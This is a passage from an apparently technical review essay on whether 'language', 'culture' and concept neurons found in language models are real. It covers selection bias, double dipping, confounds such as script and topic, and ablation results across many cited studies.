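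Rahmanisa and colleagues report one result that seems to contradict specialisation. Setting the English neurons to zero, which should switch them off, shifted answers from Indonesian towards English in 84%, 99% and 100% of trials in three models. A likely explanation is that idle neurons in gated blocks have slightly negative values, so setting them to zero raises them slightly. When the researchers instead set the neurons to a low value taken from the sentence itself (the 10th percentile), the rates fell to 34%, 5% and 10%, and the direction of the change matched the neurons' English label. This also means that zeroing a language's neurons may slightly activate them on text in other languages instead of switching them off.

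Amplification also harmed performance selectively. On XWinograd, a test of commonsense reasoning in several languages, amplifying the neurons of the question's own language changed average accuracy by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered average accuracy by 3.4 to 7.2 points.

In translation, the benefit of amplifying a language's neurons depended on whether the prompt named the target language. Rahmanisa and colleagues asked SeaLLMs-v3 7B to translate English "into the target language" without saying which. It scored 0.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. With the French neurons amplified, it scored about 25 for French. When the prompt named French, the model scored 30.5 without amplification and 29.1 with it, so amplification made up for the missing language name but did not improve the model's ability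 to translate.

### Sentences against lists of non-words

To find the parts of a person's brain that process language, neuroscientists compare activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the person reads lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this contrast to language models. They used 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 lists of twelve non-words. For each unit they compared the average size of its activation in the two conditions, m_S and m_N, with Welch's t:

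t = (m_S − m_N) / √(s_S²/240 + s_N²/240)

where s_S and s_N are the standard deviations. They kept the 1% of units with the highest t. These units are entries in the vector that each layer passes to the next, so they are not neurons in the sense used for French neurons. The study bears on whether a simple contrast in activation can find parts that a model relies on.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that setting language-selective units to zero lowered language performance far more than zeroing random units in all ten models they tested. In LLaMA-2 7B, zeroing the top 1,310 units lowered the average score on three language benchmarks from 72.4 to 40.4, while zeroing the same number of random units lowered it to 70.9. Zeroing only the top 163 units lowered it to 51.6. LLaMA-3.1-8B, however, lost less than two points when only the top 0.125% of units were removed. The selected units also responded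 more strongly to new sentences than to scrambled words, arithmetic or C++ code.

The same method worked much less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted hard with easy arithmetic to find units for demanding reasoning. To find units for social inference, they contrasted stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph. Only three of ten models showed comparable specialisation for reasoning, and only four for social inference. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the units selected for social inference lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 82% to 77%, whereas removing random units lowered it to 47%.

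Even those few positive cases now look doubtful. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, extended the test to 16 models and more benchmarks. Removing the top units did not hurt performance significantly more than removing random ones. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the units with the lowest activation did the most damage. Removing the arithmetic units also hurt social reasoning more than removing the social units did. A defender of specialisation can still argue that these failures show that contrast followed by ablation does not produce an impressive result for every contrast, since it did not for reasoning or social tasks.

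In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) offer a different explanation for the success with language. A few units in these models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and disturbing them is disastrous for the model. A method that looks for large differences in activation will tend to select these units, and zeroing them would then cause a collapse unrelated to a language network.

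This objection is only partly convincing. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves t unchanged, because the standard deviations grow by the same factor. An outlier unit can therefore reach the top 1% only if it reliably distinguishes sentences from non-words. The objection still applies to the ablation, since zeroing even a few such units could account for much of the damage.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) studies a narrower ability with better controls. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used the same t-statistic to find units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, separately for each of 67 points of English grammar. When they split the data for one point of grammar in half, the top units from the two halves overlapped by between 63% and 95%. When they instead split grammatical sentences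 into two arbitrary conditions, the overlap was 1%. If the same units ranked high regardless of the labels, that overlap would also have been large.

Removing the selected units lowered accuracy on the held-out half by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Replacing their activations with the average rather than zero also lowered accuracy more than random removal did. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek 7B to 20.9 in Gemma 3 4B. The points of grammar with the most consistent units were not the ones where removal lowered accuracy most, so consistent selection does not indicate how much the model depends on the units.

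### What use by the model leaves open

Only the experiments with languages here test both halves of the argument, that the damage affects the named group and that it spares others. AlKhamissi and colleagues could not test the second half in the same way. A model without its language units fails at every task posed in words, so nobody can check whether its reasoning has survived. Their result shows that the units matter for language, but not whether they matter only for language.

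For languages, removal and steering together are good evidence that the model uses the selected neurons, usually more for the named language than for others. They are weaker evidence for Tang and colleagues' larger claim that a small set of neurons accounts for most of a model's proficiency in a language. As Hanna and colleagues point out, ablation shows which units are necessary for a task, but not that they are sufficient. A few neurons that determine which language the model writes in could be essential even if the model stored that language's vocabulary and grammar elsewhere.

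One of Tang and colleagues' examples fits that reading. They asked LLaMA-2 70B, in Simplified Chinese, to describe standing on the summit of Mount Everest. When they turned off the Simplified Chinese neurons, the model replied in Traditional characters, switched to English and put Latin letters in the middle of the mountain's Chinese name. The reply still described a climber excited to have reached the top, so the model had evidently understood the question but failed to write consistently in Simplified Chinese.

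Neurons that are selective only for certain characters could cause the same failure, and amplifying them could also push the output towards Chinese, so script remains a serious alternative explanation.

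## The case that the selection rule produces the selectivity

Sceptics argue that the selection procedure creates much of the selectivity that researchers report. It can pick neurons that differ between groups only by chance, and it can miss whole types of response because its formula gives them low scores. It can also give a high score to a neuron that is bad at detecting the concept it is named after. Removing a set of neurons can show that a model uses them, but not that every neuron in the set is labelled correctly.

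### Chance differences among identical neurons

A quota returns neurons even when no neuron prefers either group. How selective those neurons look depends on the amount of data.

Suppose every neuron in a model fires on exactly half of all samples, whichever of two groups the samples come from. A researcher records 100 independent samples per group and compares each neuron's firing rates. The difference between the two rates has a standard error of

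√(0.5 · 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 · 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.071

The true difference is zero, but the measured differences scatter around zero with a standard error of about seven percentage points. The researcher keeps the 1% of neurons with the largest difference in favour of group A. The top 1% of a normal distribution lie on average 2.67 standard errors above the mean, so these neurons show an average difference of about 19 percentage points. They seem to fire on 59% of A's samples and 41% of B's. On new samples their average difference would be zero, because they are identical to the neurons that the researcher discarded. In a model the size of LLaMA-2 7B, the researcher would keep about 3,500 such neurons.

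The apparent difference shrinks with the square root of the number of samples:

| Independent samples per group | Standard error | Average difference in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 0.00007 | 0.0002 |

The table counts independent samples, and tokens from the same text are not independent, so Tang and colleagues may not belong in the last row even though they used 100 million tokens per language. A neuron that responds to sports vocabulary, for example, may fire throughout an article about football. Treating such linked observations as separate samples is known as pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, found it in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%.

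A standard formula converts tokens into an equivalent number of independent samples:

n_eff = k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here k is the number of texts, m is the number of tokens in each, and ρ measures how similar a neuron's responses are within a text, from 0 (no more similar than between texts) to 1 (identical). A hundred questions of 500 tokens each contain 50,000 tokens, but these are equivalent to only about 980 independent samples if ρ = 0.1, and to 100 if ρ = 1. Longer texts would barely increase n_eff, because it cannot exceed k/ρ.

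This makes little difference to Tang and colleagues' results. If their articles averaged 1,000 tokens, they had about 100,000 articles per language. Even if each neuron responded the same way to every token in an article, the top 1% of neurons with equal true firing rates in two languages would show an average difference of only 0.006. Noise that small cannot explain a neuron that fires on most French tokens and few English ones.

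The culture study is much more vulnerable to chance variation. Zhao and colleagues counted firing over all text and image tokens, which gave them many tokens, but these came from fewer than 200 usable questions for most pairings of country and language. For a neuron that fires on a quarter of all tokens, with 75 usable questions per culture and ρ = 0.09, chance alone would make the measured firing rate vary between cultures with a standard deviation of 0.015. Zhao and colleagues measured the same average spread in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The real ρ may be lower, so this doesn't prove that the differences between cultures are noise, but even a weak correlation within questions would be enough to produce differences of that size.

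*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* falls between these two cases. It selected neurons using 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia per language, perhaps 100 articles, and then tested them on separate text.

Researchers can check how much the sample matters by repeating the selection with more data. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) did this for neurons in Pythia-6.9B that have a counterpart in another model, OPT-6.7B. The set of matched neurons became more stable as the amount of text grew from 1,000 to 100 million tokens, and the study chose 10 million to balance stability against computation. The same check would work for French neurons.

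In an older case from image recognition, the share of units found to be selective depended strongly on the number of images used, although chance was probably only part of the reason. Nasr and colleagues reported that 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6%) in one layer of an object-recognition network were selective for the number of dots in an image. They used seven images for each combination of number and dot style. Zhang and Wu (2020) repeated the analysis with more images in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*. The share of selective units fell to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. With seven images, 12.8% of the units passed the test even in an untrained network with random weights.

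Zhang and Wu blamed the small sample. But the original test required a significance level of 0.01, so chance alone should have let about 1% of units pass, not 9.6%. The test also required that a unit show no significant effect of dot style, which included features such as size and spacing. With few images, the test misses weak effects of style and passes units that it would reject with more images. Many of the original units therefore probably did respond to differences between the images, but not to number alone. Some units do pass the stricter test. When Zhang and Wu trained a network specifically to recognise numbers of dots, 68% of its units passed, and about 60% still passed with 100 images per combination.

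### Double dipping

Chance differences do most harm when researchers use the same data to pick the neurons and to show how selective they are. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this "double dipping" and demonstrate it with brain scans, which measure activity in many small blocks of tissue called voxels. They used all the scans to pick the voxels that distinguished between the experimental conditions, then split the scans in half, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier seemed to recognise both the category of object that people were looking at and the task they were doing with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but the same analysis did equally well on random numbers.

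Splitting the data did not prevent circularity because the test half had already been used to help choose the voxels. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the voxels from independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the object category stayed at about 75%, which was still significant. The circular analysis had therefore failed to distinguish the real category effect from the spurious task effect.

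Double dipping can also distort a real effect. In another test, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The region looked significantly more active in A in 20 of 100 simulations, whereas a valid test would have given about five. Similarly, if a researcher picks language neurons because they fire more on French than on Japanese, the neurons may appear to fire more on French than on Spanish in those data even if they respond equally to both.

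Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one analysis of this kind. The distortion could be small or irrelevant to a paper's main claim, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all of these papers were wrong.

The distortion shrinks as the real differences get stronger. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated picking the highest scorer from many candidates and putting an ordinary 90% confidence interval around its score. The interval contained the winner's true value less than 1% of the time with no real signal, 78% of the time with a medium signal, and 89% with a strong one. In another simulation, one candidate really was better than the others. The interval was reliable when that candidate won, but when another won by luck, it missed the true value every time. A quota of several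 thousand neurons is likely to include both clear cases with roughly correct scores and marginal cases with inflated ones.

Wu and colleagues measured this inflation in language models. Besides the language ablations, they studied three other findings that researchers have compared with the human brain: concept neurons and steering, neurons tuned to numbers, and an internal map of the world. They used the same 17 models from five developers, and chose neurons on one part of the data before scoring them on another.

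A neuron's selectivity for a concept such as Paris or Einstein was measured as d′, the difference between the neuron's mean activation with and without the concept, divided by the standard deviation. In a representative model, d′ was about 6 on the data used for selection and about 2 on new data. For several concepts, d′ on new data was lower than the null, the score that the procedure gives for made-up concepts.

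If activations follow normal distributions of equal width, the best threshold sorts 99.9% of cases correctly at a d′ of 6 and 84% at a d′ of 2. The neurons at first appeared to misclassify almost no cases, but the lower figure means they misclassified about one in six. A large drop is unsurprising because Wu and colleagues had few sentences, roughly three to eight per concept in the steering experiments.

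Selecting components by the effect of intervening on them, instead of by their activation, does not avoid the problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied circuits, the small sub-networks that researchers identify this way. A component's measured effect varied greatly between inputs, and small changes to the data or settings led to very different circuits.

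### Responses that a rule cannot find

More data does not help if the selection rule can find only one kind of response. Wu and colleagues showed this with prompts of the form "The number is n", where n ran from 1 to 40. They first ranked neurons by the linear correlation between activation and n. Every neuron this method selected was monotonic, meaning its activation rose or fell steadily as n increased. None was bell-shaped, with a peak at a middle number.

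The ranking made that result inevitable. A hypothetical neuron with activation 400 − (n − 20.5)², where n is the number, peaks at 20 and 21 and falls off symmetrically on both sides. The number completely determines the activation, but the linear correlation between them is exactly zero.

Wu and colleagues then ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fitted their activations, which allows for both shapes. Among the top 30 in each model, they counted a neuron as bell-shaped if the curve had its turning point between 5 and 36 and explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line. In Llama-3.1-70B, 43% of the top 30 were now bell-shaped, but five of the seven Qwen models still had none in their top 30. Outside the top 30, every model had hundreds or thousands. A researcher who used only the linear ranking could have concluded that language models lack the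 bell-shaped number neurons that are well known from animal brains.

The exact percentages depend on the cut-offs, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Presenting the same numbers as words, such as "seventeen" instead of "17", gives better evidence that the bell shapes are real. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the bell-shaped neurons' responses to digits and words correlated at 0.59 to 0.70 on average, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. A chance bump in the responses to digits would not reappear with words. The match was weaker in most Qwen models, so some of those neurons may respond to particular digits instead of quantities.

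Only one of the four findings, the internal map of the world, held in every model however Wu and colleagues measured it. It was also the only one that did not require selecting neurons or intervening on the model. Wu and colleagues trained a linear model to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the language model's whole internal vector for its name, then tested it on other cities. It explained between 43% and 68% of the variance in all 17 language models. They infer that strict controls matter most where researchers select neurons or intervene. That is plausible, but one stable finding out of four is little evidence for a general rule.

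Scores also depend on which groups a study compares and, with some formulas, on how many. *ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for exploring neurons, defines selectivity as a concept's share of a neuron's total association with the concepts in the study. A neuron equally associated with every concept therefore scores 0.5 in a study of two concepts and 0.1 in a study of ten.

### High scores and poor detection

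A neuron can have a real, repeatable preference for a concept and still be a poor detector of it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed this for AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. They used the 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. One unit looked like a detector of Monarch butterflies, but its scores differed widely:

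- Its precision was 0.98. Precision here is the share of the 60 most activating images that belong to the class, so 59 of them were Monarchs.
- Its mean-activity selectivity was 0.92. This is (μ_A − μ_rest) / (μ_A + μ_rest), where μ_A is the mean activation on Monarchs and μ_rest the mean on all other images.
- Its recall at the top-60 threshold was 0.05. Recall is the share of all images in the class that exceed the threshold, and only 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs did.

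Precision was high because butterflies below the threshold don't lower it. Mean-activity selectivity was high because the unit's activation was zero on most of the other images, which kept μ_rest low. The activation was also zero on 72 of the butterflies.

The first two measures also often disagreed with each other. Gale and colleagues examined 2,239 units in another layer of AlexNet and found that 1,487 had a mean-activity selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

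Lowering the threshold includes more butterflies but also more of the other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the best compromise using a measure called informedness, which is recall plus specificity minus one. Specificity is the share of other images that stay below the threshold. The butterfly unit reached an informedness of 0.82, so it must have detected at least 82% of the Monarchs. But over 99% of the images above that threshold were not Monarchs. This is partly because Monarchs made up less than 0.2% of the images, so even a modest error rate on the rest produced far more false detections than correct ones.

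Rarity is less of a problem for language neurons, because researchers usually give each language the same amount of text. The hypothetical French neuron described earlier fired on 62% of French tokens, 20% of Spanish tokens and 5% of tokens in each of five other languages. It misses 38% of French tokens, and 42% of the tokens on which it fires are not French. Tang and colleagues' activity filter keeps only neurons that fire on about half or more of the tokens in some language, so none of their neurons can miss as much as the butterfly unit did. Single tokens are also a harsh test, because a neuron like this one separates languages much better over a whole sentence. In a 20-token sentence, it would fire about 12 times on average in French and four times in Spanish.

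Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures of how well a concept describes a neuron. In one test they deleted half of the concept labels at random, and in the other they added as many false labels as there were true ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

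Gale and colleagues use "precision" for the share of a neuron's top inputs that carry a given label. Oikarinen and colleagues call this recall, because they treat the concept as a prediction of the neuron's activity. When they added false labels, the measure never fell, because labeling more inputs cannot reduce that share. The measure therefore cannot show that a label is too broad, as "Monarch butterflies" is for a unit that responds strongly to only 5% of them.

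The difference in mean activation has the opposite weakness. It did not fall noticeably for about 40% of neurons when Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half the labels. For example, if a neuron's activation is 1 on a concept that appears in 4% of inputs and 0 on all others, deleting half the labels leaves the mean on labelled inputs at 1 and raises the mean on the rest only from 0 to 0.02. The score drops from 1 to 0.98, while the correlation between neuron and label drops from 1 to 0.70. With 25 equally common cultures, each makes up 4% of the data, so a difference in means would give nearly the same score to a neuron that responds to one culture and a neuron that responds equally to two.

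### Neurons for race and ethnicity

In all these examples, researchers scored neurons by their activations. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, instead used output weights to find neurons related to race and ethnicity. They first trained a linear classifier to identify which of four groups a text was about from a model's internal vectors. The classifier was about 75% accurate and gave them a direction in the vector space for each group. From the last four layers, they took the neurons whose output weights aligned most closely with a group's direction, and kept those that promote related words, such as "Hispanic" for Latino people.

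Hu and colleagues then measured the neurons' activations on test samples. If the names fitted, each set would be most active on texts about its own group. The results only partly matched this pattern. Neurons for Latino people had an average activation of 0.83 on texts about that group in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.71 in Qwen2.5-7B. Neurons for Black people also had positive values in Llama and Mistral-7B. But the values of neurons for Asian and Native American people were small or negative in several models.

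Double dipping cannot explain this pattern, because Hu and colleagues did not select the neurons by activation. Their results show that a neuron can promote words for a group without responding much to text about that group. A name based on a neuron's output weights is therefore weak evidence of when the neuron is active.

The mismatch was greater when Hu and colleagues asked the models to infer patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. In Qwen, the "Asian" neurons had an average activation of 3.9 for correctly classified Asian patients and 6.0 for correctly classified White patients. This may be because every prompt listed "Asian" among the allowed answers, and Hu and colleagues measured activation just before the model answered. Yet when they set these neurons to strongly negative values, Qwen corrected every case where it had mistaken a White patient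 for an Asian one. So neurons can influence a model's answer about a group without being selective for that group.

### Effects that remain on new data

Selection inflates scores, but several effects remain after researchers correct for it. In each of their 17 models, Wu and colleagues picked the neuron that correlated best with number on one part of the data and tested it on the rest. The correlations on the new data ranged from 0.68 to 0.98, far above the null. A d′ of 2 is also a substantial preference, at least for the concepts that scored higher than the made-up ones.

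Small samples can be enough when the difference between groups is large. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* varied the number of speech recordings used to select neurons for each emotion. The effect of intervening on the neurons stopped growing beyond about 50 recordings. If most of the neurons had been selected by chance at that point, more recordings should have replaced them with better ones and strengthened the effect. But the intervention tested the neurons as a set, so some could still have been selected by chance while the others produced the effect.

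Chance also cannot easily explain the ablation results of Tang and colleagues, because noise in the selection would make the damage match the language labels less closely.

However, tests on new data are limited because the new texts usually come from the same source as the old ones and share their confounds. A neuron that responds to accented letters would pass every time and still be called a "French neuron".

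## The case that the structure is real but wrongly named

Many selected neurons may be wrongly named, like the one that fires on accented letters. They may respond reliably to something that accompanies the group label, such as a script, a topic or a style of writing, rather than to the group itself.

Simple arithmetic shows why more text does not reveal the mistake. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of the tokens in football articles and on 10% of all other tokens, whatever the language. If football makes up half of the French corpus and a fifth of the English one, the neuron's activation probabilities are 0.50 and 0.26. In general, the gap is

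p_F − p_E = (s_F − s_E) · (a − b)

where s_F and s_E are the shares of football in the two corpora, and a and b are the neuron's firing rates on football and on everything else. The formula does not contain the sample size, so a hundred times more text would only measure the gap of 24 points more precisely. Shuffling the labels would not expose the mistake either, because that breaks the link between label and topic along with the link between label and language. Any stable difference between two corpora can produce selective neurons in this way.

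A researcher who studies a unit with only one corpus can confidently give it the wrong name. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected the sentences that most activated individual units in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. A unit's top sentences in one corpus often shared an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another corpus shared a different one. This happened partly because each corpus covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

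### The same sentences in another script

For their transliteration experiment, Verma and colleagues used about 1,000 sentences, each available in eleven languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They used a rule-based converter to rewrite text in non-Latin scripts in Latin letters, once with diacritics (marks such as the bar in ā) and once without. They ran the entropy rule separately on each version and compared the sets of selected neurons using Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

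The Jaccard similarity between the native and romanised sets was typically below 0.3, averaging about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. For two sets of equal size, these averages mean that they share about 20% and 40% of their neurons, respectively. Random sets would share less than 1%. Most of the selected neurons therefore changed with the script, but a substantial minority did not, so "near-disjoint", the term Verma and colleagues use, is too strong for the larger model.

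In a second experiment, they kept the script and shuffled the words within each sentence. The neuron sets for the original and shuffled text had a similarity of about 0.60, which means they shared about 75% of their neurons. The similarity often exceeded 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages written in Cyrillic. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so a shuffle that splits sentences at spaces would barely have changed them. But Korean and Russian do use spaces, and their neurons were stable too.

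Together, the two experiments suggest that most of these neurons depend on which tokens appear and much less on their order. Shuffling keeps most of the tokens intact, whereas romanisation replaces nearly all of them. Shuffling alone could not have shown this, because a shuffled Hindi sentence is still recognisably Hindi, and a neuron for the language itself should still respond to it.

"Script" may not be the right name for the property either. The romanised versions with and without diacritics both use Latin letters, yet their neuron sets overlapped only slightly more than the native and romanised sets did. If the neurons responded to the alphabet, removing a few marks should have barely changed which neurons were selected. But removing them may change how a tokeniser splits a word, so that "kitāb" and "kitab" become different pieces. Romanised text also shared almost no selected neurons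 with English. The neurons seem to respond to familiar strings of characters, which depend on script and several other things.

### Whether romanised text is a fair test

A neuron for Hindi can only respond to romanised Hindi as Hindi if the model recognises the language in that script. Verma and colleagues tested for this recognition by having the models translate native-script and romanised versions of the text into English. The scores below measure how close each translation was in meaning to a reference translation, with the native-script score first.

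| Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.58 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.72 / 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.14 | 0.71 / 0.19 |

Llama-3.2-1B, the model in most of the experiments, hardly understood romanised Hindi, Chinese or Japanese. Its "Hindi neurons" may have stayed inactive because the model did not recognise the language. Verma and colleagues reply that the larger models understood much more and that their overlap was still low. This is convincing for Russian, where Llama-3-8B lost little of its ability to translate, but much less so for Japanese, which even the 9-billion-parameter model mostly failed to understand in Latin letters. The average overlap also more than doubled from the smaller Llama model to the larger one, so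 better comprehension may account for some of the difference.

The converter makes the test harder than ordinary romanised text would. Many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters, but they do not follow a converter's rules. Written Urdu normally leaves out short vowels, which a letter-by-letter converter cannot restore.

A neuron's score under the entropy rule also depends on how it responds to the other languages in the comparison. Verma and colleagues romanised all the non-Latin languages together, which changed the text in those languages as well as the Hindi. Spoken Hindi and Urdu are very similar and differ most visibly in script. A neuron that responds to the words they share could look selective for Hindi while Urdu is in its own script, then stop looking selective once both are in Latin letters. Romanising one language at a time would separate this effect from a real change in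 the neuron's response.

### Which neurons matter when removed

Verma and colleagues also removed neurons and concluded that neurons matter more to a model when they survive changes of surface form. Their results support this for shuffling but not for changes of script. The table shows perplexity on Hindi as a multiple of the intact model's, so values above 1 mean damage. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons gave values between 0.95 and 1.06.

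| Hindi neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from both normal and shuffled text | 2.79 | 4.35 |
| Selected from normal text only | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| Selected in both scripts | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Selected in Devanagari only | 0.31 | 7.74 |

The first two rows come from setting the neurons to zero, and the last two from replacing their activations with their averages on English text. Intervening on the neurons that remained after the change of script had almost no effect. An appendix to the paper accordingly concludes that script-related neurons matter most, which fits this table better than the main text does.

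The sizes of the sets could also produce this pattern. The average overlaps imply that about 75% of a language's neurons are still selected after shuffling, but only 20% to 40% after romanisation. In both experiments, the larger part of the set had the larger effect. Each random control has the same number of neurons as its selected set, but the two selected sets are not matched to each other.

The perplexities look doubtful. The ratios and absolute changes that Verma and colleagues report imply that the intact Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of about 2,350 on English sentences. A model like this normally has a perplexity in the tens on ordinary English prose. In Gemma-2-2B, removing random neurons cut English perplexity to less than a third, although random damage should not make a model better at English. Verma and colleagues attribute the equally odd value of 0.31 in the table to the model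 switching to fluent English, but that would lower perplexity only if they measured it on the model's own output, not on the Hindi sentences.

The text that the damaged models wrote is more informative. Without the neurons that survived shuffling, both Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B wrote Hindi words that began in Devanagari and ended in Latin letters. Verma and colleagues did not see this after removing random neurons or neurons that had not survived shuffling. Without its Chinese neurons, Tang and colleagues' model also mixed alphabets when it described Mount Everest. Both cases suggest that some language neurons help keep spelling consistent.

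### Japanese neurons in a Persian model

The entropy rule can also return neurons for a language the model never learned. ParsBERT is a language model trained only on Persian. In *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026) gave it 1,000 sentences in each of eight other languages. All were translations of the same texts, so topic could not explain any differences between languages. They applied the entropy rule to the 768 entries of each layer's output, which are not feed-forward neurons, and assigned each selected entry to the language for which it was most selective.

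Japanese received by far the most units. Arabic, Hindi and Russian received a few, and English, French, German and Turkish received none. Historical contact between the languages does not explain this, since Persian and Turkish have influenced each other for nearly a thousand years, while Persian and Japanese have had almost no contact.

Writing systems explain much better which languages have units, because the four languages without any are the four that use the Latin alphabet. A unit that fires equally on those four and never on the others has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39, while a unit that fires only on Japanese has an entropy of zero. The rule is therefore more likely to select the Japanese unit, even if both units respond only to a writing system. If Japanese and English were the only two groups, the unit for Latin letters would look perfectly selective for English.

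ParsBERT's tokeniser probably makes Japanese stand out even more. It is a WordPiece tokeniser, which builds words from a fixed list of pieces, here learned from Persian text, and replaces any word it cannot build with a single "unknown" marker. If the list lacks most Japanese characters, many different Japanese words reach the model as the same marker, and a unit that responds to the marker will look like a Japanese neuron. Basirat and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar script and the small overlap in word pieces contribute, but they do not report how many Japanese words became unknown. That count would be easy to obtain and could settle much of the question.

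"Japanese-specific" can therefore mean only that a unit responds differently to Japanese than to the other seven languages. This preference is probably real and would reappear with new sentences. But distinguishing a language doesn't require understanding it, and someone who can't read Japanese can still pick out the Japanese page in a pile of documents. Basirat and colleagues claim more than a difference in response when they write that ParsBERT "allocates" specialised neurons to Japanese, yet nothing in the model's training on Persian would have led it to do so.

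A second group of units in the same study may also be misnamed. Most of the units selective for grammatical gender preferred the neuter, which Basirat and colleagues attribute to the varied meanings of neuter nouns. But only two of the eight languages, German and Russian, have neuter nouns, though English has a neuter pronoun. If the analysis pooled the languages, a unit that responds to Cyrillic would also seem to prefer the neuter.

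### Separating culture from language

Confounds are harder to remove for culture, because most text about a culture is in that culture's language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to subtract the language. They collected 69 datasets of proverbs, survey answers, poetry, slang and other material from six cultures, each in its own language. The entropy rule gave them a set of culture neurons from this material and a set of language neurons from Wikipedia. They defined the "pure" culture neurons as those in the first set but not in the second:

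pure Danish culture neurons = Danish culture neurons − Danish language neurons

On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. Removing these pure neurons from Llama-3.1-8B affected perplexity about 76% as much as removing all the culture neurons. It had little effect on perplexity for other cultures, and removing random neurons made almost no difference.

The subtraction removes only the language neurons that can be identified from Wikipedia, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the model stores culture separately from language. A neuron that responds to Danish slang would rank high on the cultural texts and lower on encyclopedia articles, so it would be counted as a pure culture neuron. So would a neuron that falls just inside the 1% cut-off on the cultural texts and just outside it on Wikipedia. Verma and colleagues' shuffling experiment gives an idea of how large such a remainder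 can be. Subtracting the neurons selected from shuffled text would leave about a quarter of the original set, even though both texts contain the same words.

Namazifard and Galke also found no neurons common to all six pure sets, and they infer that the models represent cultures very specifically. But the entropy rule could hardly have found such neurons, because it ranks last those that fire equally on every group.

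A replication of the subtraction gave a much weaker result. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, repeated it on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B. Only 60 of 412 Danish culture neurons and 80 of 477 German ones remained, along with 2,462 of 3,897 Chinese ones. Removing the pure neurons had little effect on perplexity in any of the six languages or on answers to English questions about the cultures. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the original culture neurons were language neurons. Namazifard and Galke had used the base model, and the settings may also have differed, so the replication does not refute their result, but it does show that the result is fragile.

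### Culture questions in a single language

In their own method, Yamamoto and colleagues held the language fixed by using English questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. The vision-language study of culture neurons had also held the language fixed. Yamamoto and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient, as Wu and colleagues did, rather than looking for selective activation. They used the product to estimate the neuron's effect on the probability of the correct answer.

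They then used two controls. In the first, they removed the question, leaving only the instructions and answer options, and subtracted each neuron's score on this version from its score on the full one. This should eliminate neurons that only help with the multiple-choice format. The second was a reading exercise whose answer was always a country named in the passage, such as the country where Matthew did his internship. They excluded the 1% of neurons that contributed most to this exercise, since those neurons might only be passing on the country's name.

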